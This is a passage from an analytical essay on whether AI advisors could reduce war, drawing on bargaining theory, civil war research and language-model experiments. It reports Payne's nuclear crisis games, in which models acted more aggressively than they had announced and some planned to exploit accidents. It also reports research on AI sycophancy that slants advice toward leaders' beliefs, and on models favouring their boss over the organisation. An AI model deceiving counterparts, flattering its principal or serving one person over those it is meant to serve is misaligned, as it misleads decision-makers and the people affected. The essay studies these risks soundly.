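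States may also be tempted to delegate because it makes their threats more believable. A rival may doubt that a leader would order a nuclear strike that would get their own country destroyed, but a machine programmed to retaliate would do so. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If both sides automated their retaliation, though, a false alarm like the one in 1983 could start a war because no one like Petrov would be there to question it. A loyal advisor might therefore recommend delegation to win a dispute even though it made an accidental war more likely.

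### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

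Claude did roughly what it had announced on 72% of turns, GPT-5.2 on 75%, and Gemini on 50%. Claude's honesty depended on the level of escalation. At the lower levels, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. In the middle range, which included limited nuclear use, only 27% matched and 70% were more aggressive than announced. At the highest levels, 40% matched and 60% were more aggressive. Opponents could see this pattern in their records of earlier turns but did not adapt to it.

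At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and in 76% at least one side threatened strategic nuclear war, meaning attacks on cities. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. The win rates below exclude games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
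|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% | 7% |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than that of the other models. Without a deadline, it was cautious, and the other models took advantage. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game that would end on turn 15, it reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover" and ordered a limited nuclear strike. Gemini twice predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back, just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating attack.

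Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return all forces to their original positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions.

In one scenario close to Schelling's problem, Payne told both players that the other was preparing a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. In one game, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. When Claude played Gemini, it identified significant gaps in the intelligence and began by returning its forces to their original positions. Gemini then de-escalated too, but Claude later escalated gradually and won.

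The games' design explains some of the violence. The more aggressive player on each turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so a player that made concessions risked losing. Strategic nuclear threats counted fully in the scoring only after someone used a nuclear weapon. The models' instructions for the first-strike scenario also stated that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistics, and that the games with deadlines had different stories from those without, so the deadline may not explain all the change.

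The LessWrong essay *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises how Payne simulated accidents. Once a player reached the nuclear levels, each action had a 5 to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more aggressive than the player had chosen, and no chance of becoming milder. Two of the three all-out wars happened because accidents turned GPT-5.2's choices of a final warning and an expanded campaign of tactical nuclear strikes into attacks on cities. Only Gemini chose all-out war. The essay is right that this makes GPT-5.2's 14% figure misleading, but accidents can't explain why nearly every game involved nuclear weapons.

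### Other experiments with language models

Earlier studies also found that models escalated. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed significantly with details of the scenario.

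Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, ran a much larger test in August 2026. They gave eight models 76 scenarios about nuclear escalation and asked each model to recommend an action for a particular country. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, but every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2%. These rates are far lower than in Payne's games, perhaps because the models answered only one question per scenario and had no opponent to defeat.

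The answers were also unstable. When the researchers asked a model the same question five times, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, the model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 31% of the time when advising North Korea but only 10% when advising the United States, although the researchers note that some differences between countries could make strategic sense. According to Jensen and colleagues, Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

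Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people complete the tasks they gave the models, so their results don't show whether the models were more warlike than human leaders. People wouldn't necessarily be restrained. In the American survey that Slovic and Lin report, more than a quarter of participants supported a nuclear strike on a city, though the survey's scenario was too different for a direct comparison with the models.

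### Role-play and aligned advisors

These experiments are better evidence about the models tested than about aligned superintelligence. Payne's models played leaders, not advisors, so no human could question or reject their reasoning. Their goals came from a short description of an invented country and a rule for winning. A real leader wants to hold a disputed province but also wants its people to survive, and an aligned advisor would have to consider both. In a game with no people to protect, a model that orders a nuclear strike to gain territory may simply be playing to win.

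The experiments show that good strategic reasoning doesn't guarantee restraint. Payne's models discussed credibility, deception and the danger of spiralling escalation, but often escalated anyway. The experiments also show that small changes in instructions can have large effects. This matters for aligned advisors because a leader's instructions will never cover everything. A leader who says that losing is unacceptable, or that a decision is needed within the hour, could get much more aggressive advice without intending to. A superintelligent advisor should be better at recognising when an instruction doesn't reflect what the leader wants, but no one can confirm this with today's models.

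### Hotlines and agreed delays

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested whether communication makes first strikes less common. In each round, AI agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. Each agent did best by attacking while the other did nothing. Peace was the second-best result, an attack by both was third, and doing nothing while the other attacked was the worst. Chupilkin used four models and ran 80 games under each set of rules.

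| Rules | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds, no messages | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents that know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents that can send public messages | 42.5% |

The messages therefore helped even though they weren't binding. When agents could send messages, nearly all the attacks came in the first round, before either agent could read what the other had written. The agents may have been more patient simply because they knew they would be able to talk. This is weak evidence about real hotlines, because governments have far more to lose and to say to each other.

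The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Rivals could add a direct link between their AI advisors, which could exchange and compare information in seconds. If A's satellites appeared to show a launch from B's territory, A's advisor could ask B's for an explanation. B's denial would mean little by itself, because B would also deny a real attack. The link would be more useful if it carried evidence B couldn't easily fake, such as readings from sensors both sides had installed at B's missile sites.

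Payne's games show why admitting an accident may not be enough. When a player's action became more aggressive by accident, only that player knew. It could publicly say the escalation was an accident, but the other side couldn't check. Some models instead planned to use the accident to look more dangerous. An advisor on a hotline might also use an accident this way if its principal would gain from it.

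Rivals could also agree to make a quick attack physically impossible, for example by storing their warheads a day's journey from their missiles. Either side would then see the other preparing to attack, which might reduce the first striker's chance of winning from 80% to 55% and make a deal possible. But if A secretly kept some missiles armed while B's warheads were in storage, A's advantage would be greater than before the agreement. And if a crisis led one side to start moving its warheads back as a precaution, the other would have to move its own or risk falling behind.

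A state whose weapons can survive an attack can avoid these problems by adopting a delay on its own. If it has well-hidden submarines, it can decide not to retaliate until nuclear weapons have exploded on its territory, so a false alarm can't trigger a launch. Its advisor can use the extra time to find out what happened. The state doesn't need its rival's agreement, but the rival benefits too, because it has less reason to fear being attacked by mistake.

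The LessWrong critic of Payne's study suggests another safeguard, a third party's AI that could veto a human decision to escalate but could never start or escalate a conflict itself. In 1983, such a system could have blocked a Soviet launch that rested only on the satellite warning. It would also have to allow retaliation after a real attack, or a rival might think it could attack unpunished. Both governments would have to trust the system not to mistake a real attack for a false alarm, and to keep working after the first missiles had landed.

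Schelling's 1960 essay *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* argued that cooperating with an enemy to prevent surprise attack can be part of a country's military policy. A loyal advisor could recommend such cooperation because its own side gains when the rival has less reason to shoot first. These measures would be easier to arrange in calm times, when moving a warhead or installing a sensor doesn't look like preparation for war.

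## Which causes of war would good advice leave in place?

Even if an advisor confirms within a minute that no missiles are coming, a leader might still order an attack for revenge or because a war would help win the next election. Fearon set such leaders aside by treating each state as a single rational actor, but he wrote that cases in which leaders enjoy the benefits of war while the population suffers the harm are "very important empirically".

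Suppose every leader hears and understands correct advice. The economist Christopher Blattman's *Why We Fight* (2022) lists five causes of war to check under that assumption. Two of them, uncertainty and commitment problems, are also on Fearon's list.

| Cause in Blattman's list | Example | Would correct advice remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misperceptions | A leader expects a quick victory that isn't possible | Usually |
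| Uncertainty | A can't tell how resolute B is | Only if A's advisor can uncover the secret or B can prove it |
| Commitment problems | A can't promise not to exploit its future strength | No, A needs a way to bind itself |
| Intangible incentives | A nation wants revenge | Only if the grievance rests on a false belief |
| Unchecked interests | A leader profits from a war that ruins the country | Not if the advisor serves the leader |

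### Mistakes about the war and the rival

Two rational forecasters can disagree because they have different evidence, but an overconfident leader misjudges the evidence already available. An advisor can therefore correct overconfidence without learning any of the rival's secrets.

The error may be about the cost of war rather than the odds of winning. In the earlier example, A could safely demand 70 or gamble by demanding 100, and the gamble made sense if B's cost of war was more than 40% likely to be high. Suppose A has overlooked the expense of occupying B afterwards, so war would cost A 40 instead of 10. The threshold is then 62.5%. If the probability that B's cost is high is 50%, A mistakenly gambles and ends up at war half the time. With good advice, A would demand 70 and get it.

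Leaders also misread motives. B may build up its army because it fears A. A may take this as preparation for an attack and build up its own army, which seems to confirm B's fear. Lake and Wan credit the political scientist Robert Jervis with an early account of this spiral, from 1978. A's advisor could point out that B began arming only after A did, or that B's new weapons would be of little use in an invasion. The advisor might still be unable to rule out an attack, since some rivals are aggressive and hide it.

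Correcting a mistake can make a leader more demanding. If A holds 40 of the prize and thinks a war would be worth 20, it will accept the current border. If its advisor correctly tells it that a war would be worth 50, A has a reason to threaten one. This need not lead to fighting if B's advisor reaches the same estimate, because B can offer A a larger share.

### Would AI tell leaders what they already think?

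These gains would disappear if advisors simply agreed with their leaders. In the November 2026 TIME essay *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo warned that AI could amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis".

One reply is that such an AI would not be aligned. An aligned advisor is honest with its principal, and a leader who wants to win a war, or avoid losing one, needs to know the real odds. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show that anyone can build an aligned advisor, and some recent research suggests that flattery is hard to avoid.

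Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the person it advises feels, so it slants its answers toward what that person would like to believe. People who don't expect the slant mistake it for information. Egorov and Sonin find that people who do expect it can correct for it but still learn less, because the AI's answers respond less to the facts. For example, a leader who knows that every forecast is 20 points too high can subtract 20. But if the advisor says "70%" whether the true figure is 40% or 60%, the leader can't tell which it is.

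An AI may also learn to flatter without anyone rewarding it for agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) argues that this can happen because people check reports less carefully when they confirm expectations. If a president asks for proof only after hearing that a war would go badly, good news becomes easier to deliver. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) attributes flattery to training on human ratings, which can teach a model to seem helpful instead of being correct. It describes a policymaker who asks whether a favoured strategy will work and gets a confirmation that leaves out the evidence against it.

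The best experimental evidence is more reassuring. In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing, forecasting the stock market and sharing money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, its advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% had expected the advice to push people further apart.

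The participants seem to have allowed for the flattery while still learning from the facts. When the researchers made the AI more flattering, the two groups converged less, but they ended up no further apart than people who had no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann also found more convergence among people who used AI at least weekly. The participants weren't deciding whether to start a war, but the experiment shows that a biased advisor can be better than none.

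A leader might also trust an honest AI too much. *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* (Calabria 2026) predicts that AI will make nuclear decision-makers overconfident, for instance about how vulnerable an enemy's forces are to a first strike. It adds that more capable systems may make fewer routine errors but mislead people more convincingly. An aligned advisor wouldn't try to mislead its leader, and a leader who understood its advice would also understand how uncertain it was. Calabria's warning therefore applies mainly to advisors that aren't fully aligned and to leaders who hear an estimate without its uncertainty.

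### Revenge, glory and ideology

A leader can want revenge without being mistaken about anything. A faithful advisor can explain the losses revenge would bring, but if the leader still wants it, the advisor's job is to help.

A wish to fight for its own sake doesn't always rule out a deal. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a prize worth 100, war would cost each side 10, and A also values the fighting itself, because it would hurt an enemy or restore A's honour.

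| What fighting itself is worth to A | A's net gain or loss from fighting | A needs at least | B gives at most | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 50 | 70 | Yes |
| 15 | +5 | 65 | 70 | Yes |
| 25 | +15 | 75 | 70 | No |

The bargaining range disappears only if A values fighting at more than 20, the two sides' combined losses from a war. In the middle row, A values fighting at more than its own losses of 10 but would still prefer a settlement that B would accept. Good military advice could then cause a war. If A's advisor found a plan that cut A's losses from 10 to 2, A would need at least 73 to settle, and B would still give no more than 70.

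Richard Ned Lebow's *Why Nations Fight* (2010) suggests that motives like these are common. Lebow examined 94 wars since 1648 that involved great or rising powers, and sometimes assigned a war more than one motive. He counted standing as a motive in 62 wars and revenge in 11, compared with security in 19 and material gain in 8. Deciding why a state went to war takes a lot of judgement, so other scholars might reach different counts.

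Even if Lebow is right, a state can want standing without wanting to fight. A rising state may accept a seat on an important council, a new title or an apology, and an advisor could look for such offers as it would for any other trade. Standing is hard to share, though, because one state often gains it at another's expense, and a leader who wants to be remembered as a conqueror will not accept a council seat as a substitute.

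Some of these wishes also rest on errors. In 1898, many Americans wanted revenge on Spain for the sinking of the battleship *Maine* in Havana, which newspapers blamed on a Spanish mine. In 1976, an investigation led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that a fire in the ship's coal bunker was the more likely cause. An advisor that could have shown this at the time might have removed much of the anger. Similarly, an advisor can dispute a leader's belief that history guarantees victory, because that belief is a prediction, but a belief in a duty to rule a territory contains no prediction to dispute.

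The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner has criticised the rationalist programme for neglecting what states want. He also argues that war is so complicated that rational experts with identical information can disagree about how a war would go. Superintelligent forecasters might weaken the second objection by agreeing more often, but they would not address the first. If fewer wars resulted from error, purposes such as glory and ideology would explain a larger share of the wars that remained.

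### Leaders who gain while others pay

Suppose that in the same dispute, A again has a 60% chance of winning and war costs each country 10. This time nobody in A enjoys fighting, but A's leader bears none of the costs and would gain 15 from a war, perhaps because voters rarely remove a leader during one. The leader values A's share of the prize as much as the country does. War is therefore worth 60 + 15 = 75 to the leader, who will reject any deal that gives A less than that.

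B expects 30 from a war, so it will give A at most 70. The two sides then fight, even if both know all these numbers and would keep any treaty they signed. A's citizens expect only 50 from the war, so they would have preferred any deal that gave A more.

Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* gives a general theory of such leaders. It defines a leader's bias as their share of the gains from war divided by their share of what the country has at risk. A ruler who owns 10% of the country's wealth but would keep 20% of the spoils has a bias of 2. An unbiased leader has a bias of 1 and weighs gains and losses as the country does. The bias can be below 1, for example if a leader expects to lose office after a defeat.

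In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an equal chance of winning. War destroys 10% of each country's wealth, and the winner takes 40% of what the loser had. On average, each country gains 20 in spoils and loses 30, so an unbiased leader stays at peace. A biased leader multiplies the gains by a bias factor and attacks if that factor is above 1.5.

Payments can sometimes prevent this. If A's leader has a bias of 2, the gains count as 40 and the losses as 30, so war is worth 10 to the leader. A payment of 5 from B also counts double, so it is just enough to persuade the leader not to fight. An unbiased leader of B would pay up to 10, which is B's average loss from war. But if both leaders have a bias of 2, both want to fight, and no payment from one to the other will stop them.

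Jackson and Morelli prove that two unbiased leaders can always avoid war if they can make payments and the recipient can commit to peace. They suggest that this may explain why democracies rarely fight each other, if democratic leaders tend to be less biased than dictators. Without that commitment, a payment can backfire by making the recipient stronger. In one of their examples, a payment of 10 raises an aggressive country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, and its leader attacks anyway. A payment of 8 barely changes the odds and keeps the peace. An advisor could help the paying country find the right amount.

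There is good evidence that what politicians personally stand to lose in a war affects how they vote on it. *No Kin in the Game*, by McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, compares members of the US Congress who had draft-age sons with members who had daughters of the same age. Those with sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, and their support recovered once the son was too old to serve. Both groups had access to much the same information about the wars, so better advice would probably not have closed the gap.

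### Whom does the advisor serve?

If B offers 70 in the dispute over the prize, two aligned advisors who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether A should accept. An advisor loyal to A's leader will recommend war, which is worth 75 to the leader, while one loyal to A's citizens will recommend accepting, since war is worth only 50 to them.

The citizens' advisor can prevent the war only if someone other than the leader has a say in the decision. For example, if the legislature must approve an attack, the advisor could show it that B's offer is worth 20 more to the country than fighting.

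The leader's advisor might also find a peaceful deal by looking for something that is worth more to the leader than it costs B. Suppose B offers A 65 and promises the leader a safe retirement abroad, which is worth 12 to the leader and costs B 1. The leader gets 77, more than the 75 from war, and B gives up only 66. The citizens also do better than they would in a war. However, B would be rewarding a leader for threatening to attack, which might encourage other leaders to make similar threats.

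An advisor that serves the citizens may also recommend war. The table shows the average wealth of citizens in A and B in Jackson and Morelli's example, with A's listed first.

| | B's leader is unbiased | B's leader has a bias of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's leader is unbiased | 100, 100 | 95, 105 |
| A's leader has a bias of 2 | 105, 95 | 90, 90 |

This is another game of Chicken. If B's leader is unbiased, A's citizens gain 5 by choosing a leader who is keener on war than they are. An advisor loyal to them might therefore recommend electing a hawk. If B's citizens get the same advice at the same time, both countries end up with leaders whom nobody can buy off.

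Citizens may also choose a hawk before they know what would be at stake in a war. A leader with a bias of 3 can extract a payment of 10 if the winner of a war would take 40% of the loser's wealth. If the winner would take 60%, the same leader will demand more than B is willing to pay, and the countries will fight. Better forecasts could help citizens avoid this mistake, but they wouldn't remove the temptation to choose a hawk.

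In practice, an AI may favor the person it works for. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked eight AI models to recommend how much a fictional company should invest. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the company's income reached a target, and cutting research or marketing would raise that income but lower later profits. The researchers told every model to be objective, and varied whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

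When the company was about to miss the target, models that reported to the chief executive increased their recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for models that reported to the board and 4.3 for those that reported to the auditor. In a follow-up, models that reported to the chief executive responded more strongly when the bonus was the chief executive's than when it was another executive's. The effect is modest, and three of the eight models, most of which were small or old by late 2026, didn't show it. But nobody had asked any of the models to favour their boss. An AI that worked in a president's office might also favour the president over the country without being told to.

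### What advice could have changed in Iraq

The 2003 Iraq war combined several of these causes. David Lake's *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010) argues that Washington and Baghdad each formed "self-deluding beliefs" about what would happen, and that private information was not an important obstacle to a deal. Lake also faults bargaining theory for ignoring the cost of governing a defeated country and the influence of domestic interest groups, both of which contributed to the war. He concludes that the study of war needs a new theory based on how people actually behave.

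Debs and Monteiro, who trace preventive war to uncertainty about a rival's investment in weapons, reply that a strictly rational account is enough to explain the Iraq War. The United States couldn't be sure whether Iraq was investing in weapons, so it could rationally go to war over weapons that turned out not to exist.

Responding on the blog Duck of Minerva, Lake called their article an important addition to bargaining theory. But he objected, in a quote in Washington Monthly, that being able to build a rational model of a preventive war "does not make it the right model". According to the same Washington Monthly article, the United States planned from the start to occupy Iraq and make it a democracy, which a theory about stopping a weapons programme doesn't clearly explain.

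If Lake is right, honest advisors in both capitals might have prevented the war by correcting what each government believed. If Debs and Monteiro are right, the American advisor would also have needed proof that Iraq had stopped its weapons programmes. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and were generally getting prompt access to sites, but their chief, Hans Blix, said in early 2003 that the remaining work would take months. The invasion began in March, before they could finish. Both accounts may be partly true. Uncertainty about the weapons was real, but it doesn't explain why American leaders expected so little trouble from the occupation. A correct estimate of that trouble would have made the invasion less attractive even with the weapons question open. It would have had less effect on interest groups that stood to gain from the war and would not bear its burdens.

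## Would AI advisors help factions settle a civil war?

Even when no leader profits from the fighting, a civil war is harder to settle than a war between states. Two states can sign a treaty, withdraw behind their borders and keep their armies in case the other side cheats. A government and its rebels have to share one country, so the rebels usually must disarm and live under the government they fought.

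*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) argues that civil war negotiations usually fail because neither side can credibly promise to keep an agreement once the other has disarmed. The two sides often do find a compromise on the issues that divide them.

### Why a fair deal can still be too dangerous

Suppose control of a country is worth 100, the rebels have a 40% chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 from further fighting. War is then worth 30 to the rebels and 50 to the government, so both would prefer a power-sharing deal that gives the rebels 40 and the government 60. But once the rebels disarm, the government can take back the 40. This is the commitment problem behind preventive war, except that here the peace deal itself causes the shift in power.

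Whether the rebels should sign depends on how likely betrayal is and what it would do to them.

| What betrayal would mean for the rebels | Worth to the rebels | They can accept a risk of betrayal up to |
|---|---|---|
| They lose their share of power | 0 | 25% |
| They also go to prison | −100 | 7% |
| The government kills them and many of their supporters | −500 | 2% |

In the last row, the rebels should reject a plan that is 95% safe. Walter observes that groups in real wars often do.

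Disarming in small steps may not help. Walter argues that it only postpones the danger, because the rebels will eventually be unable to defend themselves, and the government can wait until then. New courts and police offer little protection at first, because they are untested and their staff come from the two sides that just fought.

An outside power can make the deal safer if its troops would make the government lose more than 40 by attacking. According to Walter, this guarantee is believable only if the outside power has its own interest in the peace, enough force to punish a side that breaks the deal, and some way to show its resolve, such as stationing soldiers where the rebels assemble.

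### What happened in 41 civil wars

Walter tested the argument on 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990. Only 20% ended in a negotiated settlement that lasted at least five years, while negotiation ended 55% of wars between states.

| Civil wars | Settled | Ended in victory for one side |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations and an outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| Negotiations without a guarantee | 2 | 9 |
| No serious negotiations | 0 | 24 |

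Walter finds that all six wars with a guarantee were settled, compared with two of the 35 without one. It seems fairer to leave out the 24 wars that had no serious negotiations, but the difference is still large, since only two of the remaining 11 wars without a guarantee were settled. In the two wars settled without a guarantee, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, the rivals had no organised armies of their own to disband.

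Settlement had no statistically significant relationship with either the presence of a mediator or how easily the sides could have divided the country. This is discouraging evidence on whether AI advisors would help, since their clearest strength would be finding terms.

Six cases are too few to show that guarantees always work, and outside powers may have offered them where peace was already likely. Five years is also a short time in which to judge whether a peace will last. The Belfer Center's *Misplaced Faith in Military Integration after Civil War*, by Ronald Krebs and Roy Licklider, reports that substantial violence later resumed in Sudan and Zimbabwe, two of Walter's six successes.

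Settlements also became more common after Walter's period. Most civil wars during the Cold War ended in one side's complete defeat, but most of those after it ended in negotiation, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *How Civil Wars End* (2018). But in their journal article of the same name, Howard and Stark find that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, civil wars ended less frequently and less often through negotiation. They suggest that outside powers had come to favour stability and to oppose talks with terrorist groups.

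Later research supports Walter's view of outside forces. The political scientist Page Fortna said in an interview with Legatis (2011), *Warts and All, Peacekeeping Works*, that peacekeeping halves the risk of a return to war. A review by Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, found a strong link between peacekeeping and peace across many studies, despite peacekeeping's well-known problems. But Gowan and Stedman (2018), in *The International Regime for Treating Civil War, 1988–2017*, describe mediation and peacekeeping as effective in "relatively permissive" conditions, which are absent in many wars.

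### Wars that last for decades

Fearon's *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?* (2004) compares 128 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. A quarter lasted two years or less, and another quarter at least twelve years. Wars that grew out of coups or popular revolutions were short, with a median of 2.1 years, because the attempt to seize the capital succeeded or failed quickly.

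The longest civil wars included those in which a regional minority fought state-backed settlers, or fought the state over local oil or minerals. These wars had a median length of about 23 years, compared with about 6 for other civil wars. Wars in which rebels funded themselves with drugs, diamonds or other contraband also tended to be very long, though Fearon calls this evidence tentative.

Fearon doubts that private information can explain long civil wars, because after a few years each side has a good idea of the other's strength and resolve. If he is right, better forecasts from AI advisors might prevent a civil war or shorten its early phase, but they would do little to end a war that has already lasted twenty years.

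His explanation is that governments go through periods of weakness, for example after an economic crisis or the loss of foreign aid. A weak government may offer a region autonomy, but the rebels expect it to take the autonomy back when it recovers, so they fight while it is still weak. If the government has a 3% chance of winning in each year of fighting and the rebels have a 2% chance, the war will last 20 years on average, even if both sides would prefer some division of power to fighting.

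As with preventive war, a correct forecast could make fighting more likely, for example if an advisor predicted that in ten years voters in the capital would demand more land for settlers.

Fearon also questions whether rebels must disarm, since they could keep their guns and agree not to use them. Sudan's 1972 settlement partly did this by dividing the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners. The settlement needed only the weakest guarantee in Walter's study, a promise from Ethiopia's emperor. War returned after Sudan's president tried to merge the forces more fully and strengthen the central state. Armed rebels may therefore be safer than disarmed ones, but the government can still try to change the terms later.

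### When any faction can spoil the deal

Many civil wars have more than two sides. Escola de Cultura de Pau, a research centre in Barcelona, lists separate peace talks between Colombia's government and several armed groups. The governments of South Sudan and Chad have had to hold further talks with groups that refused to sign earlier agreements.

If five factions each have a 90% chance of keeping a deal and any one of them can break it, the deal has only a 59% chance of surviving. Factions can also hold out for more. Suppose peace would save 30 in total, and three factions each demand 15 of that to sign. Their demands add up to 45, so they reach no deal, although all of them would gain from one.

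Advisors could reduce these problems. They might draft an agreement that takes effect without the hold-outs and offers less to those who sign late, or predict which commander is likely to break away and find a post that would satisfy him.

But AI could also help a faction split. A commander who wants to leave a rebel movement needs people who can plan operations, manage money and negotiate, and an AI advisor could do much of this work. If the peace deal gives two ministries to every armed group, a group that splits in two gets four in total, so a loyal advisor might recommend splitting. A split can keep a war going after the original rebels give up. In the Philippines, the Moro National Liberation Front sought peace after losing ground, but the Moro Islamic Liberation Front replaced it as the main rebel force and the war continued.

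Peacemaking already seems to be fragmenting. PeaceRep, a research programme that tracks peace agreements, recorded 63 new ones in 2025 and found that agreements were becoming fewer and more fragmented. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) reports 65 active conflicts that year, the most since 1946.

### How UN mediators have used AI

The United Nations has used AI to consult people who have no seat at the talks. In 2020, its envoy for Yemen held the first AI-powered digital consultation of this kind, according to *Leveraging AI in peace processes* (Wählisch and Kufus, 2025). Participants anonymously answered questions about a nationwide ceasefire, the peace process and humanitarian problems. *AI & PEACEMAKING*, a description of the project, reports that more than 500 Yemenis took part, a third of them women.

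The envoy's office used Remesh, a commercial platform that lets a mediator question up to 1,000 people at once in their own dialect. AI groups their answers by theme and shows where they agree. In similar dialogues in 2020 and 2021, Libyans called for an end to foreign intervention and for unified national institutions. The Finnish peace foundation CMI (2026) reports that the UN had used the platform in more than 20 settings by March 2026.

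Toda Peace Institute's *AI Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen* (2026) describes a consultation CMI ran with 150 young people of different political affiliations in 17 governorates. They answered by voice or text through a WhatsApp chatbot when it suited them, so they didn't have to travel through a divided country to a meeting.

These projects show that mediators can hear from far more people than could attend a meeting in person. Like the Habermas Machine, the projects look for common ground, but their participants were mostly citizens, not commanders who would have to give up their armies. None of the published results shows that a consultation persuaded an armed group to accept terms it had refused.

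AI may also give the two sides different facts. Wählisch and Kufus cite a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5, now a very old model, reported 34% fewer casualties on average from Israeli airstrikes when asked in Hebrew than in Arabic. Shulman's expectation that rivals' AI systems will give the same answer depends on removing biases like this one.

### Advisors on the government's computers

The government may control most of the country's data centres, electricity and internet connections, which a rebel group's advisor may depend on. It could then cut off the advisor or read the rebels' questions, as a rival state hosting the model could, and it might also tamper with the answers. Wählisch and Kufus warn that internet access in conflict zones may be controlled or manipulated, and that AI tools often need computing power and stable networks that are expensive and unreliable there. Rural rebels would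 be at a particular disadvantage. In Colombia at the end of 2020, about two-thirds of people in urban areas had steady internet access, compared with less than a quarter in rural areas.

Suppose the rebels have a 40% chance of winning with their advisor but 20% without it. If the government can switch the advisor off, war is worth 10 to the rebels, not 30. The rebels may not know this, because the government would keep its access secret until it was ready to attack. They would then demand too much, and the government would have reason to fight rather than explain why they should accept less.

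The rebels could avoid this by running a smaller model on their own machines, but its advice would probably be worse. They could also rent computers abroad, but they would then depend on a foreign government that might have its own aims in the war. A mediator could host equally good advisors for every faction in a neutral country and keep them running after the settlement. But offering an advisor to every new armed group would give factions more reason to split.

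### One settlement, step by step

The 1979 agreement that ended the civil war in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, shows where an AI advisor could have helped. The white-minority government had been fighting the Patriotic Front, whose leaders included Robert Mugabe.

The ceasefire required the Front's fighters to gather at assembly points, where they would be easy targets. The negotiators therefore placed the assembly points far from Rhodesian army bases, and many were close enough to the border for the fighters to escape. An AI advisor could search maps for such sites. It could also use satellite images and radio traffic to tell a local shooting from the start of an offensive, which matters because frightened groups react strongly to even small violations. But it could not stop either side from using the pause to rearm. Nigeria's government refused a ceasefire in its civil war because it expected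 the rebels to rearm.

Monitoring disarmament is easier than making it safe. AI could compare lists of fighters with payrolls and weapons records to estimate how many guns a group is hiding. But a disarmed group may not survive an attack even with an hour's warning. In Rhodesia, the Patriotic Front signed only after Britain agreed to station 1,200 Commonwealth troops there until a new government took office. Mugabe later called the troops' presence at the assembly points "really vital".

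The first election then had to decide who would govern. Black Zimbabweans made up 97% of the population, so the end of white rule was predictable without AI. In a closer contest, an accurate forecast might lead the expected loser to keep its weapons. An advisor could look for terms that make losing less dangerous. In Zimbabwe, white Rhodesians got 20% of the seats in the lower house of parliament, kept control of the air force and could hold British citizenship. The new government could later go back on the first two terms, but only Britain could withdraw the citizenship.

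The two sides also had to combine their forces into a single army. Advisors could propose ranks, quotas and training plans, but these would not determine whom the soldiers would obey in a crisis. Mugabe had said in 1977 that he would rather the Front control the army and his opponents hold every seat in parliament than the reverse.

### Armies that both sides have audited

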